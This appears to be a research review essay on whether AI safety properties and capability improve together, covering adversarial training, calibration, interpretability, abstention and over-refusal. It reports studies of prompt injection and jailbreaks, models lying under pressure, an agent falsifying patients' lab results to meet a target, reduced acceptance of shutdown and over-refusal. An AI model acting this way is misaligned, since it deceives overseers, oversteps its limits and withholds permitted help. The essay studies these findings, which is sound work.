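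Where capability is a mediator, the synergy is real but indirect. Suppose robustness training raises capability by 0.5 units, each unit of capability raises truthfulness by 0.6, and the training also raises truthfulness by 0.1 in ways that don't involve capability. Then

$$\text{total effect} = 0.1 + (0.5 \times 0.6) = 0.4$$

An analysis that compares trained and untrained models of equal capability will measure only the direct effect, 0.1, and leave out three quarters of the benefit. A developer who wants to know how much more truthful robustness training will make a model needs the total effect, 0.4. The direct effect is useful for judging whether robustness training does anything for truthfulness that other ways of raising capability would not.

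The direct effect is also harder to estimate, even if researchers randomly choose which models receive the training. Suppose the models differ in the quality of their data, which accounts for half of the variation in capability that the training doesn't explain. One unit of data quality raises capability by 1 and, separately, truthfulness by 0.4. A trained model will then have worse data than an untrained model of the same capability, by 0.25 units on average, because the training made up the difference. The worse data lowers its truthfulness by 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 units, so the estimated direct effect is zero instead of 0.1. The estimate of the total effect is still 0.4, because it isn't adjusted for capability.

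A simple example shows why correlations can't distinguish a common cause from a mediator. Put all three variables on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, and let each arrow have a strength of 0.8. If capability causes both robustness and truthfulness, it correlates 0.8 with each, and they correlate 0.64 with each other. If robustness raises capability, which raises truthfulness, the three correlations are exactly the same. The partial correlation between robustness and truthfulness is zero in both cases, and testing more models would not help. The two diagrams differ only in what happens when someone intervenes:

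| Intervention | Capability is a common cause | Capability is a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Raise robustness by 1 and change nothing else directly | Truthfulness stays the same | Capability rises by 0.8 and truthfulness by 0.64 |
| Raise capability by 1 | Robustness and truthfulness each rise by 0.8 | Truthfulness rises by 0.8 and robustness stays the same |

Both diagrams predict that raising capability will raise truthfulness. An experiment that makes a model larger or lets it reason for longer can therefore show that capability improves a safety property, but not that one safety property improves another. Developers do much of their safety work after pretraining, when a model already has most of its knowledge. This timing suggests that a common cause is the more natural explanation for most correlations across models.

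Safety work can also lower a capability score. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests abstention, which means declining to answer when the available information doesn't support an answer. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain raised its rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 49.1% to 22.7%. The fine-tuned model declined to answer 395 of about 700 answerable questions, and the original model had answered 43.2% of those 395 correctly. These abstentions account for about 24 of the 26 points lost, so the model didn't necessarily become less knowledgeable. If a capability score counts abstentions as wrong answers, researchers who adjust for it may mistake a more cautious model for a less knowledgeable one.

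### Varying how long a model reasons

The same model can answer the same question with more or less reasoning while its pretraining, safety training and developer's priorities stay fixed. Varying reasoning effort therefore introduces far fewer confounders than varying the model.

Zaremba and colleagues varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without adversarial training against the attacks they used. In one group of tests, the prompt told the model to ignore everything between two tags and solve a mathematics problem. The attacker controlled the text between the tags and tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. One attack filled the space between the tags with many examples of the wrong behaviour. For an attack of any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased. In some cases it rose at first, apparently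 because a model that reasoned very little couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions either.

Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content policies, without knowing how much reasoning the model was using. They collected 20 successful prompts at each of five levels of reasoning, and Zaremba and colleagues then tried each prompt at the other four.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
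|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The number of attempts doubled between the lowest and highest levels but hardly changed across the middle three. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, the gap between 11.0 and 22.6 would be about twice its standard error. This is reasonable evidence of an effect, but not of its exact size.

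Extra reasoning helped little where the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker that rewrote harmful requests to sound innocent succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues think this was partly because the automated grader counted some information as harmful that OpenAI's policies allow. The result fits their comparison with a judge, who can't resolve a case well if the law is unclear.

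They also answer the charge of safetywashing. They accept that longer reasoning is a gain in capability, but point out that similar jailbreak tests correlated negatively with capability in 2024, so the tests are unlikely to be simply measuring capability. This is a good reply. It also suggests that "capability" is too broad a term here, since longer reasoning improved a kind of robustness that larger training runs had not improved.

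Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in 12 open models with reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. They tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model has to process. QwQ-32B ignored the hidden instructions about 35% of the time with the smallest budget and 75% with the largest. The share of tests in which it kept a secret contained in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusal rates for plainly harmful requests hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B's stayed around 70%. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain on prompt injection to their prompts, which explicitly told the models not to follow other instructions.

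The picture reversed when they examined the reasoning itself instead of the final answer. For a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as the budget grew. Wu and colleagues offer a simple reason. If each token has at least a probability $p$ of containing something unsafe, the chance that a chain of $L$ tokens contains it somewhere is at least

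$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If $p$ is one in ten thousand, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. An unsafe thought does little harm if nobody sees it, but it can do harm if an attacker can read the reasoning or if the model uses tools while it reasons.

The benefit of reasoning also depends on earlier safety work. For a version of o1 with vision, increasing reasoning to the highest level only reduced the failure rate on images altered to mislead it from 46% to 39%. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, propose that extra reasoning helps only if the model can already interpret the attacked input well enough to follow instructions about it. They compared three vision-language models with different amounts of adversarial training, using the attacker's loss, which is higher when it is harder to force a model to produce a chosen sentence. Adding a warning to ignore text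 in the image raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1 for the most heavily trained model, but only from 7.0 to 7.2 for the one with moderate training. The attack still succeeded against the model with no adversarial training. In a separate test, a larger reasoning model gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers made its image encoder more robust. In the worked example above, this would mean that the effect of 0.6 per unit of capability isn't constant.

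### Why longer reasoning is not the same as more capability

The link between reasoning and resistance to attack depends on whether an experimenter sets the amount of reasoning or only observes it. Zaremba and colleagues found that asking for more reasoning generally made attacks less successful. But at every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often than usual in the runs where the model happened to reason for longest.

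*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides models' errors into a consistent part (bias) and an inconsistent part (variance). When a model answered the same question many times, inconsistency accounted for a larger share of the error in the answers with longer reasoning. Giving the model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced that share. A model probably reasons at length partly because it is struggling, so a correlation between reasoning length and safety can have the opposite sign to the effect of asking for more reasoning.

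More reasoning can also make a model worse at its task. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models to count two objects after reading irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% when it reasoned at length.

Gema and colleagues also gave models multiple-choice questions about being switched off. As the models reasoned more, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. For OpenAI's o3 it rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek-R1 it stayed near 71%. They concentrated on this task because its trends were unusually clear, while most of the 15 safety tasks they tried gave flat or noisy results. With so many combinations of model and task, a few clear trends could arise by chance. A model's answers to these questions are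 also weak evidence of what it would do.

Honesty seems to improve with reasoning, though perhaps not because the model reasons better. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something, such as missing out on a raise by crediting a colleague. The models either answered immediately or first wrote 1 to 64 sentences of reasoning. They favoured the honest option about 80% of the time when they answered immediately, and generally more often the longer they reasoned.

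If good arguments in the reasoning were what made the models more honest, a reader of that reasoning should be able to predict the decision. Yuan and colleagues removed any sentence that gave the decision away and asked another model to predict it from the rest. It was right about 97% of the time when the decision was honest, but only 53% of the time when it was deceptive, which is close to chance. Deceptive answers were also more likely to change when the researchers reworded the question, sampled a new answer or added noise to the model's internal activity. Yuan and colleagues suggest that dishonest answers are less stable, so almost any extra processing tends to move the model away from them. If so, their experiment is evidence that reasoning makes these models more honest, but only weak evidence that capability does.

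### Varying the size of a model

Varying model size is a more direct way to change capability. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They fine-tuned the models to classify texts, then attacked them by adding optimised strings of characters. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the text correctly beforehand, which kept ordinary mistakes out of the robustness score.

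Size helped models resist attacks on some tasks but not on others. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference in comparing the lengths of two words.

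The exception was refusal of harmful requests, where each larger Qwen2.5 chat model resisted attacks better than the one before. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the chat models had received and the classifiers had not. In separate experiments, they found that larger models needed fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training, although they used more compute. The explanation is plausible, but the refusal test also involved a different task from the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. If the explanation is right, capability makes safety training more effective but doesn't replace it. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* expresses the hope of finding training techniques that make as many safety properties as possible rise with capability, and this would be an encouraging sign.

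*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from a smaller comparison of three reward models, which score other models' answers during training. None had any known adversarial training. Attacks that inserted sentences into the text worked better against larger models, while the middle-sized model was generally the most robust overall.

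Larger models don't seem to be better at abstaining when they should, either. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as what dose of a drug to give a dog whose weight the user hasn't mentioned. Increasing the parameter count from 8 billion to 405 billion in the Llama 3.1 family had almost no effect on the average rate of correct abstention.

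### Training that raises capability and lowers safety

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning training improved accuracy on mathematics and science questions, but correct abstention fell by 24% on average. Letting the models reason for longer usually raised accuracy further and left abstention unchanged or worse. This is close to a within-model comparison, so differences in pretraining can't explain the result.

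The models often noticed the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models expressed doubt more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, which were often definite and sometimes relied on invented information. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that models identify missing information early in their reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for correct answers train models to answer even when they shouldn't.

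Training on harmless subjects can also weaken refusal. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested models before and after extra training in mathematics, science or programming. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the resulting reasoning models did so for 60% to 95%. The reasoning models sometimes justified helping, for example by assuming that the user was a security professional. Yet when asked whether the requests were safe, these models correctly labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe.

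Better reasoning does not necessarily make models comply with harmful requests. When Yong and Bach added only 50 examples of safe reasoning to the training of one 7-billion-parameter model, it refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning performance. The original training seems to have directly affected the model's willingness to help, separately from its effect on ability. In a comparison across models, that effect could easily look like a harmful consequence of capability.

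### Knowing what is true or right without acting on it

These results suggest that capability alone is not enough to make a model safe. Knowledge lets a model tell the truth or follow a rule, but the model must also be disposed to do so. In 2024, capability correlated positively with several tests of knowledge but not with many tests of behaviour.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, designed a test that separates honesty from accuracy. They first put a model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false, such as writing a press statement for a company with something to hide. They then ask it about the same fact several times in a neutral way to find the answer it gives consistently. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts that answer, whether or not the answer is correct, so a model can be honest but wrong, and a knowledgeable model can still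 be dishonest.

Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.873 with accuracy and −0.599 with honesty, so larger models tended to be more accurate but lie more often under pressure. Among the leading models of early 2025, the share of cases in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

The scoring probably exaggerates the negative correlation. A model with no consistent answer to the neutral question can't contradict itself, so Ren, Agarwal and colleagues don't count it as lying. Suppose two models each lie half the time when they have a consistent belief. If one has consistent beliefs on 50% of the facts and the other on 90%, their honesty scores will be 0.75 and 0.55. The more knowledgeable model looks less honest because it has more opportunities to lie. The result is still good evidence that scale alone didn't produce honesty,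 but it doesn't establish that scale made models more willing to lie.

Agents can also act in ways they judge to be unethical. One scenario in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* asks an agent to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25, on the pretext that they might be data entry errors. When the researchers later showed models records of their own misconduct, the models often judged it unethical.

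Greater capability wouldn't obviously have prevented this. In 80 runs each, OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model misbehaved 36.2% of the time and the 20-billion-parameter version 28.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between developers was much larger. Claude Opus 4.7 did not misbehave in any of its 80 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, also a leading model at the time, did so in 43.8%.

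## The view that one safety property directly improves another, tested on adversarial training

The most direct test of whether one safety property improves another is to train the same network design twice, once normally and once with a method that improves a single safety property, and compare the two networks' other properties. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with adversarial training of image classifiers. They found that networks trained to resist attack were less overconfident, easier to interpret and often better at adapting to new tasks, even though they classified ordinary images less accurately.

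These experiments are the best evidence that work on one safety property can directly improve others. Both networks have the same architecture and number of parameters, so a difference between them can't be due to model size. It could still be due to a change in capability, because adversarial training changes what a network learns and takes more computation, and some of the robust networks had extra training data. But the robust networks lost ordinary accuracy, so higher accuracy can't explain any improvement in their calibration.

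A harder problem is that researchers can vary only the training method, which may do several things at once. Adversarial training makes a network's output change more smoothly as the image changes, and this smoothness might produce both the robustness and the other benefits.

Most of the original experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and used classifiers that are tiny by current standards. Work from 2025 and 2026 found more evidence for some of the side effects and caveats for others.

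### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small, where the loss measures how wrong the network's output is for a given image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, changed the goal, so that the network has to do well on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce:

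$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label, $L$ for the loss and $\delta$ for the attacker's change to the image. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes the attacker may make. A perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ usually defines this set by limiting how much the attacker may change any pixel. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change people hardly notice.

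The maximisation inside the brackets is the attack. Finding the exact worst case is too hard, so they approximated it with projected gradient descent:

1. Pick a random starting image within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which shows whether a higher pixel value would raise or lower the loss.
3. Change every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
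4. Move any pixel that has gone over the budget back to the limit (the projection).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, each round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where sgn keeps only the sign of each gradient and $\Pi$ is the projection. For CIFAR-10, training used seven rounds with a step size of 2. If a pixel's original value is 100, the attack has to keep it between 92 and 108. A pixel that starts at 103 and rises each time would go to 105, then 107, and then stop at 108.

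The training procedure then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. By Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, this also reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but in practice the loss fell steadily. Mądry and colleagues also attacked individual images from 100,000 random starting points and always reached similar losses, so a similar method probably wouldn't find much worse cases. Each of the attack's seven rounds needs a gradient calculation before the weights are updated, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation.

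A wide network reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. The adversarially trained version reached 87.3% on ordinary images and 45.8% on images altered by a stronger, 20-round attack. Small networks trained against a strong attack ended up giving the same answer for every image, which made them impossible to attack but useless as classifiers. So adversarial training depends on the network having enough capacity.

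### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained a narrower CIFAR-10 network against adversarial perturbations of several maximum sizes to measure how much accuracy it lost on unmodified images. With ordinary training, the network classified 92.2% of these images correctly.

| Budget (out of 255) | Ordinary accuracy after adversarial training | Accuracy under attack after adversarial training | Accuracy under attack after ordinary training |
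|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

At a budget of 8, the narrow network lost 12.6 points of ordinary accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' wide network lost 7.9. This fits their finding that larger networks do better under adversarial training, although the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that a trade-off can be unavoidable. In their example, the correct label is either +1 or −1. One feature of the data matches the label 95% of the time, and many other features are each only faintly related to it. Averaging the faint features gives more than 99% accuracy. But an attacker who shifts each of them slightly can make the average point to the wrong label. If $p$ is the reliability of the strong feature and $e$ is a classifier's error rate on ordinary data, its accuracy under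 attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

If real images resemble this example, adversarial training makes a network stop using information that is useful but easy to tamper with. Its accuracy falls, but it isn't necessarily worse in every respect, so ordinary accuracy is an incomplete measure of its capability.

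The effect of adversarial training on ordinary accuracy also depends on the amount of data. With few training images, adversarial training raised accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as the training set grew and eventually became a loss. Regularisation, meaning any constraint that keeps a network from fitting accidental patterns, typically has this effect. It could also explain some of the other side effects of adversarial training.

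### Calibration

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust image classifiers from a public leaderboard with ordinary versions of the same architectures. It defined overconfidence as a network's average confidence when it is wrong. The robust networks were consistently less overconfident, even on ordinary images.

The robust networks' calibration figures look even better, but are hard to interpret. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, their average calibration error was 0.19, compared with 0.67 for the other networks. Under the usual definition, a network that is right 95% of the time and overconfident throughout can't have an error above 0.05, because its confidence can't exceed 1. The study's formula includes an exponent that might explain the 0.67. If the exponent is set very high, the result depends on the worst-calibrated group of answers.

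Higher accuracy didn't cause any improvement in calibration here, since the robust networks were usually less accurate. Shen's small language models, by contrast, became better calibrated because their accuracy rose while their confidence stayed about the same. When accuracy falls, confidence has to fall further for calibration to improve. For example, if an ordinary network has 95% accuracy and an average confidence of 98%, a robust network with 87% accuracy is better calibrated on average only if its average confidence is between 84% and 90%.

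A network can become less confident without its confidence becoming a better guide to which of its answers are wrong. One test is how often it is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. For one wide architecture on ordinary images, Grabinski and colleagues report 0.933 after ordinary training and 0.885 after adversarial training, so the robust network's confidence was slightly less informative. Under a projected gradient attack, the figures were 0.278 and 0.964. The ordinary network was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones, while the robust network's confidence still distinguished them well.

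The attack was similar to those used in training, which makes the robust network's advantage less surprising. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that robust networks adapt too closely to such attacks, and conclude that these networks are not better calibrated in general. Adversarial training was also not the only difference within the pairs, because some of the robust networks, but none of the ordinary ones, had used external data.

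Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, found a link of another kind. They sorted test images by how large a change it took to fool an ordinary network, then divided them into ten equal groups. The network was badly overconfident on the images that were easiest to attack and almost perfectly calibrated on the hardest. (On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the very easiest group was an exception.)

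This is a correlation across images, so it doesn't show that making a network more robust would improve its calibration. The difficulty of an image may cause both. If an image lies close to the boundary between two classes, a small change can push it across, and the network is also more likely to misclassify the original image. Difficulty would then confound the correlation across images, much as capability can confound correlations across models.

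Qin and colleagues used the link to improve label smoothing, which trains a network towards less than full confidence in the correct answer, such as 90% instead of 100%. Their version lowers the target most for images that are easy to attack. They compared it with other methods on the same architecture, including a form of adversarial training that also lowers the target confidence for attacked images. The table shows calibration error under the usual definition, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

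| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.025 | 0.061 |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 0.024 | 0.080 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.043 |
| Label smoothing | 0.011 | 0.028 |
| Label smoothing based on ease of attack | 0.006 | 0.023 |

Adversarial training barely changed calibration on CIFAR-10 and worsened it on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's raw scores by one number before turning them into probabilities, did much better. It doesn't change which answer the network gives, so it improves calibration without changing the network's accuracy or the boundaries between classes. A developer who only wants better calibration has little reason to use adversarial training.

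Poor calibration can make a network look robust. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) examines several adversarially trained models that were extremely overconfident. Simple temperature scaling before the attack significantly reduced their measured robustness, probably because extreme confidence leaves the gradients close to zero, which gives a gradient-based attack little information about how to change the input.

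More recent work supports a limited benefit. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (Cheng, Modi and colleagues, 2025) notes that adversarial training mainly corrects overconfidence, and adds a second kind of training example to correct underconfidence. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) gives a more encouraging result for guard models, language models that judge whether a text is safe. Training that made their judgements more robust to rewording also improved calibration about as much as temperature scaling did, while accuracy stayed the same or improved. This method differs from the worst-case training described above, and better accuracy may account for part of the gain. Still, the comparison is within-model, and calibration improved without being a training goal.

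### Interpretability

The first evidence on interpretability came from a kind of saliency map that plots the gradient of the loss at each pixel, which shows how strongly a small change to that pixel would affect the loss. In experiments they called exploratory, Tsipras and colleagues found that these maps looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible features for adversarially trained ones.

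In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared an ordinary and a robust version of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. For each network, they recorded the values in the second-to-last layer for a target image, then altered a different image until it produced nearly the same values. The altered image often still looked like the starting image when they used the ordinary network, but it came to look like the target when they used the robust one, even if the target belonged to a class that wasn't in the training data.

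They also altered images to increase a single value in that layer. With the robust network, this produced recognisable features, such as stripes, without the extra corrections that such images usually need. Greater accuracy can't explain either result, because adversarial training had reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 57.9%.

Smoothing is a better candidate than adversarial training for the cause of gradients that people find meaningful. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) examines randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over many copies of an image, each with random noise added. The resulting classifiers also had meaningful gradients, so adversarial training isn't necessary to produce them. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) derives a mathematical link between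 these gradients and training on noisy images.

A short calculation shows how adversarial training has a similar effect. If the budget $\varepsilon$ is small, the loss is nearly linear within it, and the attacker's best move is to shift every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. The worst-case loss is then approximately

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

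Adversarial training therefore keeps both the ordinary loss and the sum of the absolute input gradients small. This $\ell_1$ penalty tends to push many gradients to zero and leave a few large ones, so the saliency map becomes sparse, with most pixels blank. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the sparse maps of adversarially trained networks to this type of implicit regularisation. The penalty also makes the network harder to attack, since no small change to the image can raise the loss very much. Robustness and clearer maps can thus both result from one constraint on the gradients.

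More robustness does not always give better gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that on CIFAR-10, gradients aligned better with the structure of natural images as robustness rose to an intermediate level, then worse as it rose further. On a version of ImageNet with small images, excessively robust networks lost both accuracy and alignment. The influence also seems to work in the other direction. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), training a network directly to have meaningful gradients made it more robust, as one would expect if the two properties have a common source.

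Besides being sparse, a good saliency map should be stable, so that it doesn't change much without good reason, and faithful, so that it marks the pixels the network really uses. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirms that adversarial training makes maps sparser and more stable when random noise is added to the image. But it could make them less stable relative to changes in the network's output, so a robust network's maps are not automatically trustworthy. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps as well restored much of this stability while largely preserving sparsity and faithfulness.

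The benefit is doubtful outside images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that in other kinds of data, the features that survive attack may not be ones that people recognise. Adversarial training on such data can make a model's behaviour harder to explain and the explanations less accurate. For photographs, attacks can be limited to small pixel changes that people ignore, but an equivalent limit for, say, medical records or financial data would be much harder to choose.

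### Transfer to new tasks

Transfer learning adapts a network trained on one task to another task. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that adversarially robust networks transferred better than standard ones on many of 12 image classification datasets. This was unexpected because networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually transfer better, and robust networks tend to have lower accuracy.

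In one set of tests, they kept the network's features fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top of them. The best robust network scored higher than the best ordinary network on all 12 datasets, though some differences were negligible. The average gain, calculated from their results, was 5.1 percentage points. Much of it came from CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose from 81.3% to 95.5%, and CIFAR-100, where it rose from 60.1% to 81.2%. Without those two datasets, the average gain was 2.7 points. When they retrained the whole network for each dataset, the average gain over all 12 was only about 0.8 points.

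Here the gain clearly persists despite the fall in ordinary accuracy. The table shows results for three architectures, each fully retrained on CIFAR-10. The robust versions were trained with a perturbation budget of 3, measured as the total length of the change to the image rather than per pixel.

| Architecture (study's label) | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, robust | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, robust |
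|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 73.66% | 56.78% | 96.08% | 97.27% |
| D | 65.26% | 50.05% | 95.86% | 96.91% |
| F | 60.97% | 41.03% | 95.55% | 95.99% |

Each robust network was at least 15 points worse on ImageNet but slightly better on CIFAR-10. Among six robust networks with the same budget, ImageNet accuracy accounted for 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy. Salman and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness each help transfer separately, and that adversarial training increases robustness but reduces accuracy.

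Adjusting for accuracy makes the benefit look larger, but the comparison is then between different architectures. A robust network with architecture A had 66.1% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 65.3% of the ordinary network with architecture D, and scored 2.8 points higher on CIFAR-10. Keeping both architecture and accuracy the same would require weakening the ordinary network in another way, such as stopping its training early.

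Regularisation may explain part of the gain, though not every restriction on what a network learns works equally well. Salman and colleagues compared robust networks with networks trained to ignore texture, which is another such restriction, and the robust ones transferred better on every dataset they considered. But they also chose the best perturbation budget for each dataset, which gave adversarial training an extra setting to adjust. They used separate runs to choose the budget and to measure the final results, so lucky runs don't explain the results. A fairer comparison would still tune an ordinary regulariser just as carefully.

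The best budget also seemed to depend on image resolution. It was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, whose tiny images had to be enlarged, but roughly ten times smaller for the other datasets. When Salman and colleagues shrank all the images to the size of CIFAR-10 and enlarged them again, the other datasets behaved much like CIFAR-10. Enlarged images lack fine detail, which puts a network that relies on it at a disadvantage. Adversarial training may help mainly by making the network rely on coarser features. Salman and colleagues offer a similar explanation but don't regard the evidence as final.

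Transfer is also closer to a capability than to a safety property. Adversarial training therefore lowered one measure of capability, ImageNet accuracy, and raised another, transfer performance. A researcher who used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score would conclude that robust networks are less capable, and could mistake their better transfer for a benefit unrelated to capability.

### Robustness training for language models

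Text complicates adversarial training because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel. For language models, unlike image classifiers, the most important side effect is over-refusal. A model that refuses every request resists every jailbreak, much as a small image classifier that always gives the same answer resists every attack. A gain in jailbreak robustness is therefore useful only if over-refusal doesn't rise with it.

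*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that repeatedly disables the internal features a model uses to refuse, so that the model has to learn other ways of refusing. Because this could lead the model to refuse everything, the training data combine harmful requests with harmless ones that the model should answer. An adjustable weight in the training objective sets the balance between safety and usefulness. If more robust refusal automatically helped a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the harmless examples would matter less.

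*AdvChain* (2025) reports a better combination for reasoning models. Its training examples contain deliberate mistakes in the reasoning, followed by corrections. In some of them, the model starts to hesitate over a harmless request and then recovers. The trained models refused far fewer harmless requests than models with conventional safety training, and their capability changed little. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy rose from 92.8% to 93.4% on one mathematics test and fell from 51.3% to 49.3% on a harder one, while its coding score fell from 37.6% to 36.5%. A large change in capability is therefore unlikely to explain the lower over-refusal. But the hesitation examples directly taught the model not to over-refuse, so the improvement isn't a side effect of robustness in the way that clearer saliency maps were.

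Neither method solves the min-max problem that Mądry and colleagues posed for images. The image results can't show what would happen if a method did, because an image classifier has no equivalent of refusing to answer.

Comparisons across language models don't supply the missing evidence. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests among 21 models. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. The models also had different post-training. If robustness training raised over-refusal but some developers corrected for it afterwards, the correlation across models could be close to zero.

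## The view that shared training recipes and developer choices explain the links

Developers rarely improve one property at a time. A new release usually combines a better base model with new data for mathematics and programming, new safety data and another round of learning from preferences. If truthfulness and jailbreak robustness both rise from one release to the next, that may be because the developer worked on both. On this view, the common cause is the training recipe, which includes the data, the training methods and the priorities behind them.

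Controlling for capability does not remove this common cause. Suppose two safety scores each depend on capability with a strength of 0.6 and on the developer's safety effort with a strength of 0.5, and that capability and effort are unrelated. If every variable has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the two scores is 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61. The partial correlation after controlling for capability is (0.61 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.39. Neither property affects the other in this example, but a researcher could easily mistake the 0.39 for synergy.

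### Evidence from open recipes

Most developers keep their training recipes secret, but *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes the data and each stage of post-training for a family of models of the same name. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built these models on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trained the models on example answers to about 939,000 prompts. Roughly 12% of the prompts concerned safety or other requests a model should decline, and 36% concerned mathematics.

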